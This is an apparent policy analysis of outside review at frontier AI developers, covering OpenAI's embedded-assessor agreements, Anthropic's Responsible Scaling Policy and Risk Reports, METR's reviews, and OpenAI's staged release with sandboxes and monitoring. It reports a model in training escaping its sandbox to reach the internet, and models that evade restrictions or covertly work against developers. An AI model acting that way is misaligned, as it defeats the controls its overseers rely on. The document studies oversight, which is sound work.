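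Charnock and colleagues want much more than this. They propose that assessors work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Assessors would get any information they ask for unless the company gives them a specific reason for refusing. The company could redact sensitive details but not findings it dislikes, and the assessors would tell readers whether a redaction affects the conclusions. Serious problems would go to the board and, if other measures fail, to a government body.

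Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting assessors into their offices. Assessors may learn trade secrets by accident or find something that leads to a lawsuit, and staff have to spend time helping them. To address these concerns, Charnock and colleagues propose vetting and supervising assessors, limiting what they take away, and requiring a waiting period before they can work for a competitor. Companies can adopt these measures without limiting what assessors see on site, because the measures mostly restrict what information leaves with them.

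Even continuous assessment would not be a gate, though, unless some decision had to wait for the assessors' findings.

### OpenAI's agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the resulting agreements with four outside evaluators. OpenAI also linked the programme to pledges it had made to the White House.

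Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi quotes many of the terms, and the assessors published some themselves:

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and staff | It cannot freely publish what staff tell it |
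| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records | The alignment assessment covers a single run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests, transcripts and safety documents | It can publish nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
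| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

The assessors have more time than evaluators had in the summer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. If all six work full time, that is about 100 person-weeks, compared with six for the summer review of monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December. But a developer that releases a model every six weeks, as Heron's does, would release two more during Apollo's four-month assessment.

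Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and office space. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This right is useful because it lets readers know when OpenAI has withheld evidence.

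Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is in a different position because it will help OpenAI monitor training runs, debug unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. Thezvi compares this to contract work. The newsletter also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Independent reviewers, as defined earlier, did not build the model, and anyone who helps debug a training run has helped build it, at least a little. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a developer should not count it as the outside reviewer at a gate.

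METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is assessing, and it can look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. A wider assessment of monitoring is planned, but the two organisations had not settled its scope when OpenAI announced this.

### Redactions and what staff say

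Under the most unusual part of its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo may publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it finds the gap in the logs. If there are no logs, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

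There is a case for this rule, because an engineer may be wrong and a company should be able to correct a rumour before it appears in a public report. But the rule is strictest when nobody wrote the information down, which is also when an interview is most useful.

OpenAI also selects the employees who take part, although Apollo can suggest candidates, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if someone who is not on OpenAI's list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee with a safety complaint would probably prefer that the company not hear of it first.

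The redaction terms are better than they were in the summer. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Transluce keeps editorial control and can disclose when OpenAI's restrictions have made a meaningful difference. However, OpenAI may ask it to redact intellectual property "and other non-public information". Nearly everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public, so the effect of this clause will depend largely on how often OpenAI uses it.

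Transluce's unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can take concerns directly to the committee if talking to executives does not resolve them. This may be the most valuable term in the agreement for directors who otherwise depend on managers for information.

### Does this amount to employee-level access?

Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees learn a good deal from overhearing colleagues disagree, and an assessor limited to a fixed list of documents and contacts is much less likely to find a problem that nobody anticipated.

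Thezvi quotes sharp criticism from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside safety collaboration. They argued that the structure makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access after Altman had promised far more. The three are in a dispute with their former employer, so their claims call for some caution, but the published terms support much of what they say about access. The newsletter adds that the dismissals could make remaining staff more careful about what they tell assessors.

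Mother Jones objects that OpenAI has given each assessor different terms and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. Different terms can be reasonable, since someone who studies training runs needs different records from someone who studies tests. But they make the assessments hard to compare, and a company that negotiates separately with four organisations can learn which restrictions each will accept. Standard terms like those Brundage and colleagues propose would remove that advantage.

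OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it has a process for giving them company statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. CNA noted that developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to a rival.

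The worry about secrets justifies vetting people and keeping devices on the premises, but it is a weaker reason to restrict conversations. Apollo's researchers will already see unreleased models and training data, and talking to an engineer about whether a monitor works seems unlikely to reveal anything more valuable to a competitor. The lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with a pilot, though METR, Charnock and colleagues, and others had published detailed proposals before OpenAI signed.

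Critics have also noticed that none of the four assessments is mainly about whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which thezvi considers the primary job of an embedded evaluator. Apollo and METR are looking for misbehaving models, and Transluce is looking for weak tests. A governance audit would cover whether OpenAI's leaders approved a model before the Safety Advisory Group had finished its review. The assessors might hear about such an approval by chance, but they aren't assigned to check for it.

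The ban on publishing results about internal-only models matters most for the decision to deploy a model internally, which outsiders already know least about. Transluce will see at least one such model. If it finds that OpenAI's tests miss deception in that model, it can tell OpenAI and the board committee, but not the public while the model stays inside the company.

Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with an assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would get access to more models, as well as information on how test results inform release decisions. An outsider would then examine an approval gate itself, although the two sides have not yet agreed on the details.

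## Replacing a review of each model with a periodic report on all models

Until early 2026, Anthropic had to write a separate safety report on each notably stronger model before deploying it. Now it publishes a Risk Report that assesses its covered models together every three to six months. This is the clearest documented case of a developer combining gates, because the old and new rules are both public and METR has reviewed several of the company's reports.

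The rules come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original 2023 version, in which Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. By July 2026 the company had issued nine versions of the policy, five of them that year.

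### Version 2.2: separate decisions on danger and safeguards

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first compared a new model with the last one they had fully assessed. If it was not "notably more capable", a term the policy defined numerically, they needed no further tests. Otherwise they mapped the most likely ways someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe, tested whether it had the necessary skills, and forecast how much its results might improve before the next round of testing. They had to test versions without safety training, because refusals can make a model seem less capable than it is.

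Staff then wrote a Capability Report arguing that the model was far enough below every capability threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided whether the argument was sound. If staff could not make the case, Anthropic had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold.

In that event, the same two executives had to make a second decision, on whether the safeguards were good enough. Staff wrote a Safeguards Report for each required standard of protection. One standard covered misuse and the other covered theft of the model's weights. For misuse, staff had to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get seriously dangerous help from the model. Meanwhile, staff ran a follow-up capability assessment to check that the model had not also reached the next threshold, where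 these safeguards would be too weak.

Suppose Heron's developer had used these rules and could not rule out that Heron would help a science graduate make a known pathogen. The Safeguards Reports would cover Heron's filters and the security of its weights. The follow-up assessment would test whether Heron could also give substantial help to a state weapons programme. The developer could release Heron if the assessment found that it could not and the safeguards passed. If the safeguards failed, the developer would have to find equally strong interim measures or withdraw the model.

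After deciding to proceed, the executives had to send their decision, the report and any feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust "before moving forward". The Trust is an external body that Anthropic also consults on changes to the policy. Neither the board nor the Trust had to agree, but both had a chance to object before the release.

Outside experts had no guaranteed part in the decision. Anthropic promised to seek their input while it developed its assessments, and said that it "may" seek it again before the final decision. On high-stakes issues, the executives would "likely" ask for outside feedback before deciding. A developer can meet these commitments without any outsider reading the finished report.

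### Version 3.4: one report for all covered models

Anthropic replaced this process in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its policy, which it has revised four times since. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, each Risk Report covers every publicly deployed model. It also covers internal models if they could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this condition.

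The report sets out what the models can do, what safeguards they have, how much risk remains from each threat, and whether Anthropic thinks the benefits justify that risk. The company can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) runs to more than 60 pages and concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2, with about a page on the others. The section also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is the family of models being assessed.

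Anthropic's experts draft the report, colleagues look for weaknesses, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve it and decide on any deployment or development plans that depend on it. The board and the Trust are told promptly after the approval, but the two executives no longer have to inform them before acting on the report.

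The board and the Trust have gained power in one case. Anthropic may conclude that the AI industry as a whole is creating a high level of risk, but argue that its own models add little because competitors' models are just as dangerous. A company in a race would find this argument the most tempting. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both bodies must explicitly approve the report. Version 2.2 gave them no such veto over a deployment.

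Between reports, Anthropic must publish a separate "off-cycle" analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. The Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployments, so an internal gate remains between reports. But version 3.4 no longer requires the formal case that a Capability Report had to make before that approval.

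### When an outsider must review the report

Outside review of a Risk Report is mandatory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has "significantly redacted" the public version.

A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Models cross it if they can replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace, plausibly in large part because of automation, in a way that seems likely to lead to still faster progress. A model that was extremely dangerous in biology but poor at AI research would not meet the definition, however much Anthropic redacted.

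Redactions are significant if readers of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that redactions are significant. At least 200 employees see the unredacted text and can complain if they think the public version leaves out too much.

This definition does not cover evidence that a developer withholds without redacting anything, which can also leave readers unable to check a report. Anthropic's February 2026 report summarised an internal survey and other material that the public could not see. METR noted in its review that Anthropic had not asked it to comment on any specific redactions, although the report relied heavily on non-public evidence.

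The Trust can close this gap. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, it has been able to request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewer. Anthropic must also brief the Trust regularly. But thezvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report, and recommends that it request one next time.

Anthropic has to choose reviewers who know how tests for dangerous capabilities can mislead and who have reasons to be candid. The need for candour rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the individual reviewers and their managers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers and managers must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. These independence rules are stricter than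 those OpenAI has published for its embedded assessors, and they would probably exclude a firm that also helps debug the developer's training runs.

Reviewers receive the report within a week of its submission to the board and the Trust, redacted only where the law requires it. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must keep confidential information secret but may otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them. The board and the Trust normally get the report only after the executives approve it, so a mandatory review can begin after the decision it concerns. Anthropic says it will try to work towards having the review finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

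### A model released the day after a report

Suppose Heron's developer adopts version 3.4 and releases a new model, Heron 2, the day after publishing a Risk Report. If it waits the full six months before its next report, and sends that report to the board on the day of publication, the calendar looks like this:

| Date | Event | Days since Heron 2's release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Coverage date: the report describes models deployed by this day | – |
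| 31 March | The developer publishes the report | – |
| 1 April | The developer releases Heron 2 | 0 |
| 30 September | Last day for the next report, the first to cover Heron 2 | 182 |
| 7 October | Last day to send it to an outside reviewer, if a review is mandatory | 189 |
| 6 November | Day by which the developer asks for the reviewer's comments | 219 |

A developer that releases a model every six weeks would release four more before Heron 2 appeared in a Risk Report. The wait would have been even longer, at 212 days, if Heron 2 had been released on 2 March, the day after the coverage date, because the March report could have left it out. If the developer published the next report after three months instead of six, the wait from 1 April would fall to about 90 days.

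The developer must publish an analysis with the release only if it judges Heron 2 to be significantly more capable than its predecessors. Otherwise, the public gets only a system card, the document of test results that Anthropic publishes with each new model. Version 3.4 does not define "significantly" numerically. Even when an off-cycle analysis is due, it is not subject to the rules on mandatory outside review or the Trust's power to request one, which cover only Risk Reports. Heron 2 could therefore cross the threshold for automated research and be on sale for seven months before a required outside review appeared.

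Something similar happened in 2026, although no rule required the reviews. Anthropic's August Risk Report described its models as of 15 July, and METR's two reviews of the report appeared 97 and 113 days after that date. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that two more internal models, Models 3 and 4, finished training between August and October. Anthropic therefore had stronger models than any in the report by the time outsiders had commented on it.

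### The two versions compared

| Property | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Is this model far enough below the thresholds? If not, do its safeguards meet the required standard? | How much risk do the covered models pose, and do the benefits justify it? |
| Evidence | Full tests of each notably more capable model, and a separate report on each safeguard standard | Tests and safeguards for every covered model, with similar models analysed together, as of a date up to 30 days before publication |
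| Reviewer | Internal teams; outside review before a decision optional | Internal teams; outside review mandatory in one narrow case or if the Trust asks |
| Timing | Before deployment | Every three to six months, with an extra analysis for a significantly more capable model |
| Power | No deployment without the required case; board and Trust told before the company proceeds | Executives decide; board and Trust told after approval, but can block a case that rests on competitors' risks |
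| Record | Published summaries of the reports on each deployed model | A public report that discloses every redaction, and a public outside review where one is mandatory |

The rewrite slightly expanded outsiders' formal role, although critics might expect it to have clearly weakened outside review. Neither version 2.2 nor the rewrite requires outside review before a decision. Both promise that a third party will check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

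Risk Reports also give outsiders more information about internal deployment. Under version 2.2, Anthropic expected to send details of models it did not release to the US government rather than the public. Risk Reports cover some of these models publicly. Each report must review internal deployments since the last one and discuss whether they still seem reasonable.

Periodic Risk Reports are a weaker check on individual models than Capability Reports were. A model that did not meet the standard in its Capability Report could not go ahead without stronger safeguards. A Risk Report can conclude that the danger is considerable and still approve the company's plans, provided that it explains why. Most models also come out between Risk Reports, so the reports cannot serve as a gate for them.

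Combining the reports has also reduced the attention they give to hacking. Version 2.2 set no threshold for hacking ability, but it committed Anthropic to testing for it and documenting notable results alongside its Capability Reports. The August Risk Report concentrates on misalignment, automated research, and biological and chemical weapons, and Thezvi finds it odd that hacking is not among the main threats. The omission is hard to defend after a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations' systems, even if Anthropic tests for hacking elsewhere.

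### What METR saw and where it disagreed

METR has reviewed Anthropic's risk documents repeatedly since October 2025, although Anthropic's policy did not require the company to seek these reviews. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR saw both redacted and unredacted drafts.

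Anthropic wrote a similar report on Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the record of changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026), the company had found it increasingly hard to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for research ability, and the assessments had become more subjective than it liked. METR (2026) reviewed both the February text and a revision Anthropic supplied on 3 March. METR saw five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

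METR's most detailed published criticism concerns the first periodic Risk Report, also from February 2026. Anthropic had concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could, with modest improvements to the tools around it, replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

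METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several problems with this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so someone who thought the chance was 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought it was zero. Employees could see from the survey's title and introduction that it would help rule a higher risk level in or out, which may have nudged them towards reassuring answers. Anthropic asked the five people who initially chose a more worrying answer to clarify what they meant, but did not follow up with those who gave reassuring answers.

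Anthropic then wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called this a significant issue, and Anthropic was expected to correct the sentence. METR published two versions of its review, one of the report as written and one that assumed the correction, so readers can see what outside scrutiny changed. In the first, METR (2026) says it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion based on the report alone.

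METR accepted the conclusion because of other evidence. Its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had done so. At a pre-release gate, METR would not have had those months of public use as evidence, and would have had to ask for much more information or object.

The review also took longer than the 30 days the policy envisages. METR began on 6 March, sent a list of disagreements on 25 March and published on 8 May, 63 days after it started. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and the report did not apply to it. Thirty days seems too short for a reviewer who wants to ask questions and check the answers.

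METR did not review the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a serious omission in that report, which had not considered possible risks from the platforms where contractors rate the answers of Anthropic's models. In August, Anthropic raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low" and said that the discovery made other similar problems more likely.

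An outside biosecurity reviewer might also have missed this, since the report Anthropic would have given them did not mention the platforms. The correction supports using periodic reports, because writing each one requires revisiting the last.

METR saw more evidence for one of its two reviews of the August report than for the other. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied solely on the internal version of the report and describe their work as relatively lightweight. For its review of the section on automated research, METR also had a great deal of other internal data. This included benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers, according to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

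With this access, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed their early-warning threshold, although Anthropic had said in August that they had not.

### Who controls what reviewers publish

In the spring, Anthropic could veto the publication of METR's review. It did not use the veto, and METR said it wanted future agreements to allow only redactions. Anthropic still had a veto over the misalignment review in October and again made no redactions. In November, METR said that Anthropic could redact non-public information and that METR could tell readers when it had done so.

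Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the wider study behind the November review. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

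That is a good reason to keep the details from the public, but it leaves readers relying on METR's judgement. A second outside reviewer with the same access could have checked the reasoning without revealing anything to competitors. Because METR is the usual reviewer, its blind spots also carry over from one report to the next.

METR's finances are at least reassuring. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from developers, though developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free.

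### The threshold that makes review mandatory

Whether Anthropic's models count as "highly capable" became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the company's use of its own AI. Anthropic's threshold is also a doubling. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who thought, based on the assessment and the policy, that the company had already crossed that threshold.

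Anthropic seems to have reached the same view within days. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a short Swedish news item, relays an observation that the company had changed its share-offering documents by 10 November, replacing a warning that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated AI development with a statement that it "has met" it. Techkoll also cites the Financial Times as reporting that Anthropic had activated part of its policy on the eve of its stock market listing.

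If so, the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, should meet the first condition for mandatory outside review. Whether it meets the second will depend on how much Anthropic redacts. Light redaction seems unlikely, given what Anthropic removed from METR's assessment of the same subject.

The episode also shows why the trigger needs an outside check. Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold, and it revised the definition in July, a month before reporting that it had not. The revision clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools dramatically speed up research but other factors slow it enough to keep overall progress constant. Anthropic reasonably explained that the threshold is meant to capture the start of runaway improvement. Still, a developer that both writes and applies the definition can postpone a mandatory review without breaking any rule, so it mattered that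 METR's finding did not depend on Anthropic's own judgment.

### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy, and what critics object to

Anthropic's main argument for version 3 is that catastrophic risk depends on what every developer does. If one company pauses while others continue with weaker protections, the least careful developers set the pace of development, and the company that paused can no longer do safety research at the frontier. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It retains some commitments to delay, mainly for cases in which Anthropic has a clear lead or its competitors have strong safety measures.

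Anthropic also thought that its earlier approach had only partly worked. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* quotes the company as having hoped that such policies would become voluntary industry standards or inform laws. GovAI credits the policies with laying a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, but Anthropic complained of slow progress on federal rules in the United States.

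Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on the new version, had pushed for the change for about a year. He welcomed the Risk Reports and the move towards outside review, and thought some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi summarises Karnofsky's view as a preference for ambitious goals over specific commitments, which Karnofsky thinks were a mistake.

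Anthropic's experience offers some support for the idea that a report staff have months to prepare can be better than several rushed ones. In 2024 it began doing full assessments every six months instead of every three, because the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and better methods. Version 3.4 introduced the coverage date for a similar reason, so that authors would not have to incorporate last-minute changes.

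Thezvi's main objection is about trust. People had made important decisions assuming that Anthropic would not go ahead if doing so was dangerous, and Thezvi argues that withdrawing this promise makes future agreements harder to reach, between developers and with governments. Thezvi credits Anthropic with announcing the change before breaking the old rule. In a second post on *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Thezvi treats flexibility as the new document's basic design principle, and so pays less attention than usual to its exact wording.

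The old promise had an exception. A footnote in version 2.2 of the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a competitor crossed a threshold without equivalent protection, provided that Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the US government to act. Version 3 made that exception the normal basis for the policy. Critics are right to regard this as a large change, because a company that invokes an exception must at least admit that it is doing so.

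The argument about competitors concerns whether Anthropic should promise to stop, and has little to do with how often it writes reports. Anthropic could keep periodic Risk Reports and still tell the board and the Trust about each major release beforehand, as it had to in 2025. It could also send off-cycle analyses to an outside reviewer. The review might set it back a few weeks against its competitors, but telling the directors first would cause almost no delay.

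## Releasing in stages with a review before each one

OpenAI ties its reviews to the progress of each model, not to a calendar as Anthropic does with its Risk Reports. In the phased process that OpenAI described on 18 November 2026, a model starts in a closed research environment, then goes to employees for practical work, and finally to people outside the company. OpenAI requires a safety review before each move.

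### Three stages and their protections

OpenAI uses several protections at once and relies on different ones as a model advances. The table combines its November account with its other published rules.

| Stage | What the model can reach | Main protections | Evidence before the stage begins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Training and test systems cut off from the live internet | Sandboxes and monitoring | An approved safety case for any job in which a model acts as an agent |
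| Internal deployment | The internet, Slack, company code and infrastructure | The model's own alignment, system-level controls, live monitoring | Tests of alignment, and of how well monitors can follow the model's reasoning |
| External deployment | Customers' computers and data | Alignment, system-level controls, safeguards against misuse | A report on capabilities and, above a threshold, one on safeguards; findings from internal use |

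During research, OpenAI does not yet trust a model to behave well, so it limits what the model can access. Each model runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with few privileges, and further barriers separate the whole cluster from the internet. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models continuously try to break out, to test whether the barriers hold against models of that ability.

Software also enforces the research gate. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, describes Control Room, a central service that OpenAI introduced in November. Any research job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough. Whenever a job needs output from the model, Control Room checks whether the job may continue. If Control Room fails, every job stops.

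OpenAI built this after a failure on 20 September 2026, when a model in training exploited a misconfigured address system to get onto the internet, where it reached a public chatbot. Monitors flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Staff expected the run to stop automatically, but it did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month before the incident, teams that receive a top-priority alert have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and otherwise should pause the activity.

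OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. Control Room can now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Faster shutdown fixes only part of the problem, because OpenAI acknowledged that staff had been confused about whether the run should stop at all.

Once employees start using a model for their work, a sandbox can no longer provide most of the protection, because they may connect the model to the wider internet, Slack and the company's code. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, and watches especially for models that evade restrictions or send sensitive data to unauthorised destinations. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. In August, it estimated that its new research monitoring uses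 roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

### Which reviews the safety bodies must see

OpenAI requires a safety review at each step but is much less specific about who takes part. Its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Read strictly, this wording allows a model to move from research to internal use without either body seeing the case. OpenAI may only mean that routine cases do not need a committee, which would be sensible, but then it matters a great deal who decides which cases are routine.

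OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covers every frontier model that the company plans to release, as well as significant agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance what its systems can do. Before deployment, staff must run automated tests on the model and send the Safety Advisory Group a Capabilities Report. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts.

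If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews a Safeguards Report. It can recommend deployment, request more tests of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. The option of a narrower release makes phasing useful, since a model that is too dangerous to release to everyone may be acceptable for a few vetted users. The framework also tells the group to make its requests as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible", which is odd because the group may need to disrupt a launch to do its job.

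OpenAI's leadership can reject any of these recommendations. The company records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. When OpenAI made the board committee independent, the committee gained the power to delay releases until they met safety criteria, according to Tweakers' *OpenAI versterkt toezicht met interne commissie die AI-releases kan blokkeren*. That article discusses releases, so it does not establish whether the committee could also delay a move into internal use.

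OpenAI had already combined some of its internal oversight by the time it published the framework. According to a spokesperson quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company had consolidated "all governance" under the advisory group, while several teams shared the technical work. A single committee can see how risks interact, but if it misjudges a model, no other internal committee is likely to catch the mistake. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) recommended that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the group. That would give the group real power at the approval gate, but it would not make its members independent.

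### High and Critical models

The framework sets its High and Critical thresholds in three areas.

| Area | "High" ability | What High requires | "Critical" ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Helps a novice create a known threat | Security controls; misuse safeguards before outside release | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat without human help |
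| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks | The same, plus safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or plans and executes new kinds of attack alone |
| AI self-improvement | Is worth a capable mid-career research engineer to every OpenAI researcher | Security controls | Fully automates AI research |

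Only the cybersecurity row requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. A model that reaches High for self-improvement needs security controls against theft but not these safeguards, even though it would do most of its work inside the company, helping to build its successors. The framework partly fills this gap by suggesting a separate report on misalignment if such a model can also carry out long tasks without direction.

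The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the 2025 version for taking misalignment during internal deployment seriously, but objects that the sections on safeguards set no level of assurance, which leaves the framework short of a real commitment. This criticism is fair because the framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the people who decide what is sufficient also want to release the model.

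At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate standards for safeguards and security. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level, and in August 2026 it promised a revision. But when it declared on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached the Critical level, it was still linking to the April 2025 version. Its Frontier Governance Framework (2026) leaves the older document as the foundation.

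On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 18 August, some Astra training and tests met the new requirements and could run, but many other jobs remained paused.

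It is debatable whether this counts as the halt the framework requires. In OpenAI's favour, the halt lasts only until suitable standards exist, and the company had defined stronger ones by mid-August. But it wrote them while the release of a valuable model depended on meeting them, which makes it harder to trust that they are strict enough. Publishing an updated framework before anyone knew how Astra would score would have avoided much of this doubt.

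### What employees find before customers do

Staged release gives reviewers evidence that no test before deployment can supply. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) described a model trained for long tasks that the company had given to a limited group of employees. The model failed in new ways that existing tests had missed, and customers would have discovered these failures if it had gone straight to them. OpenAI paused access and used what it had learned to build new tests.

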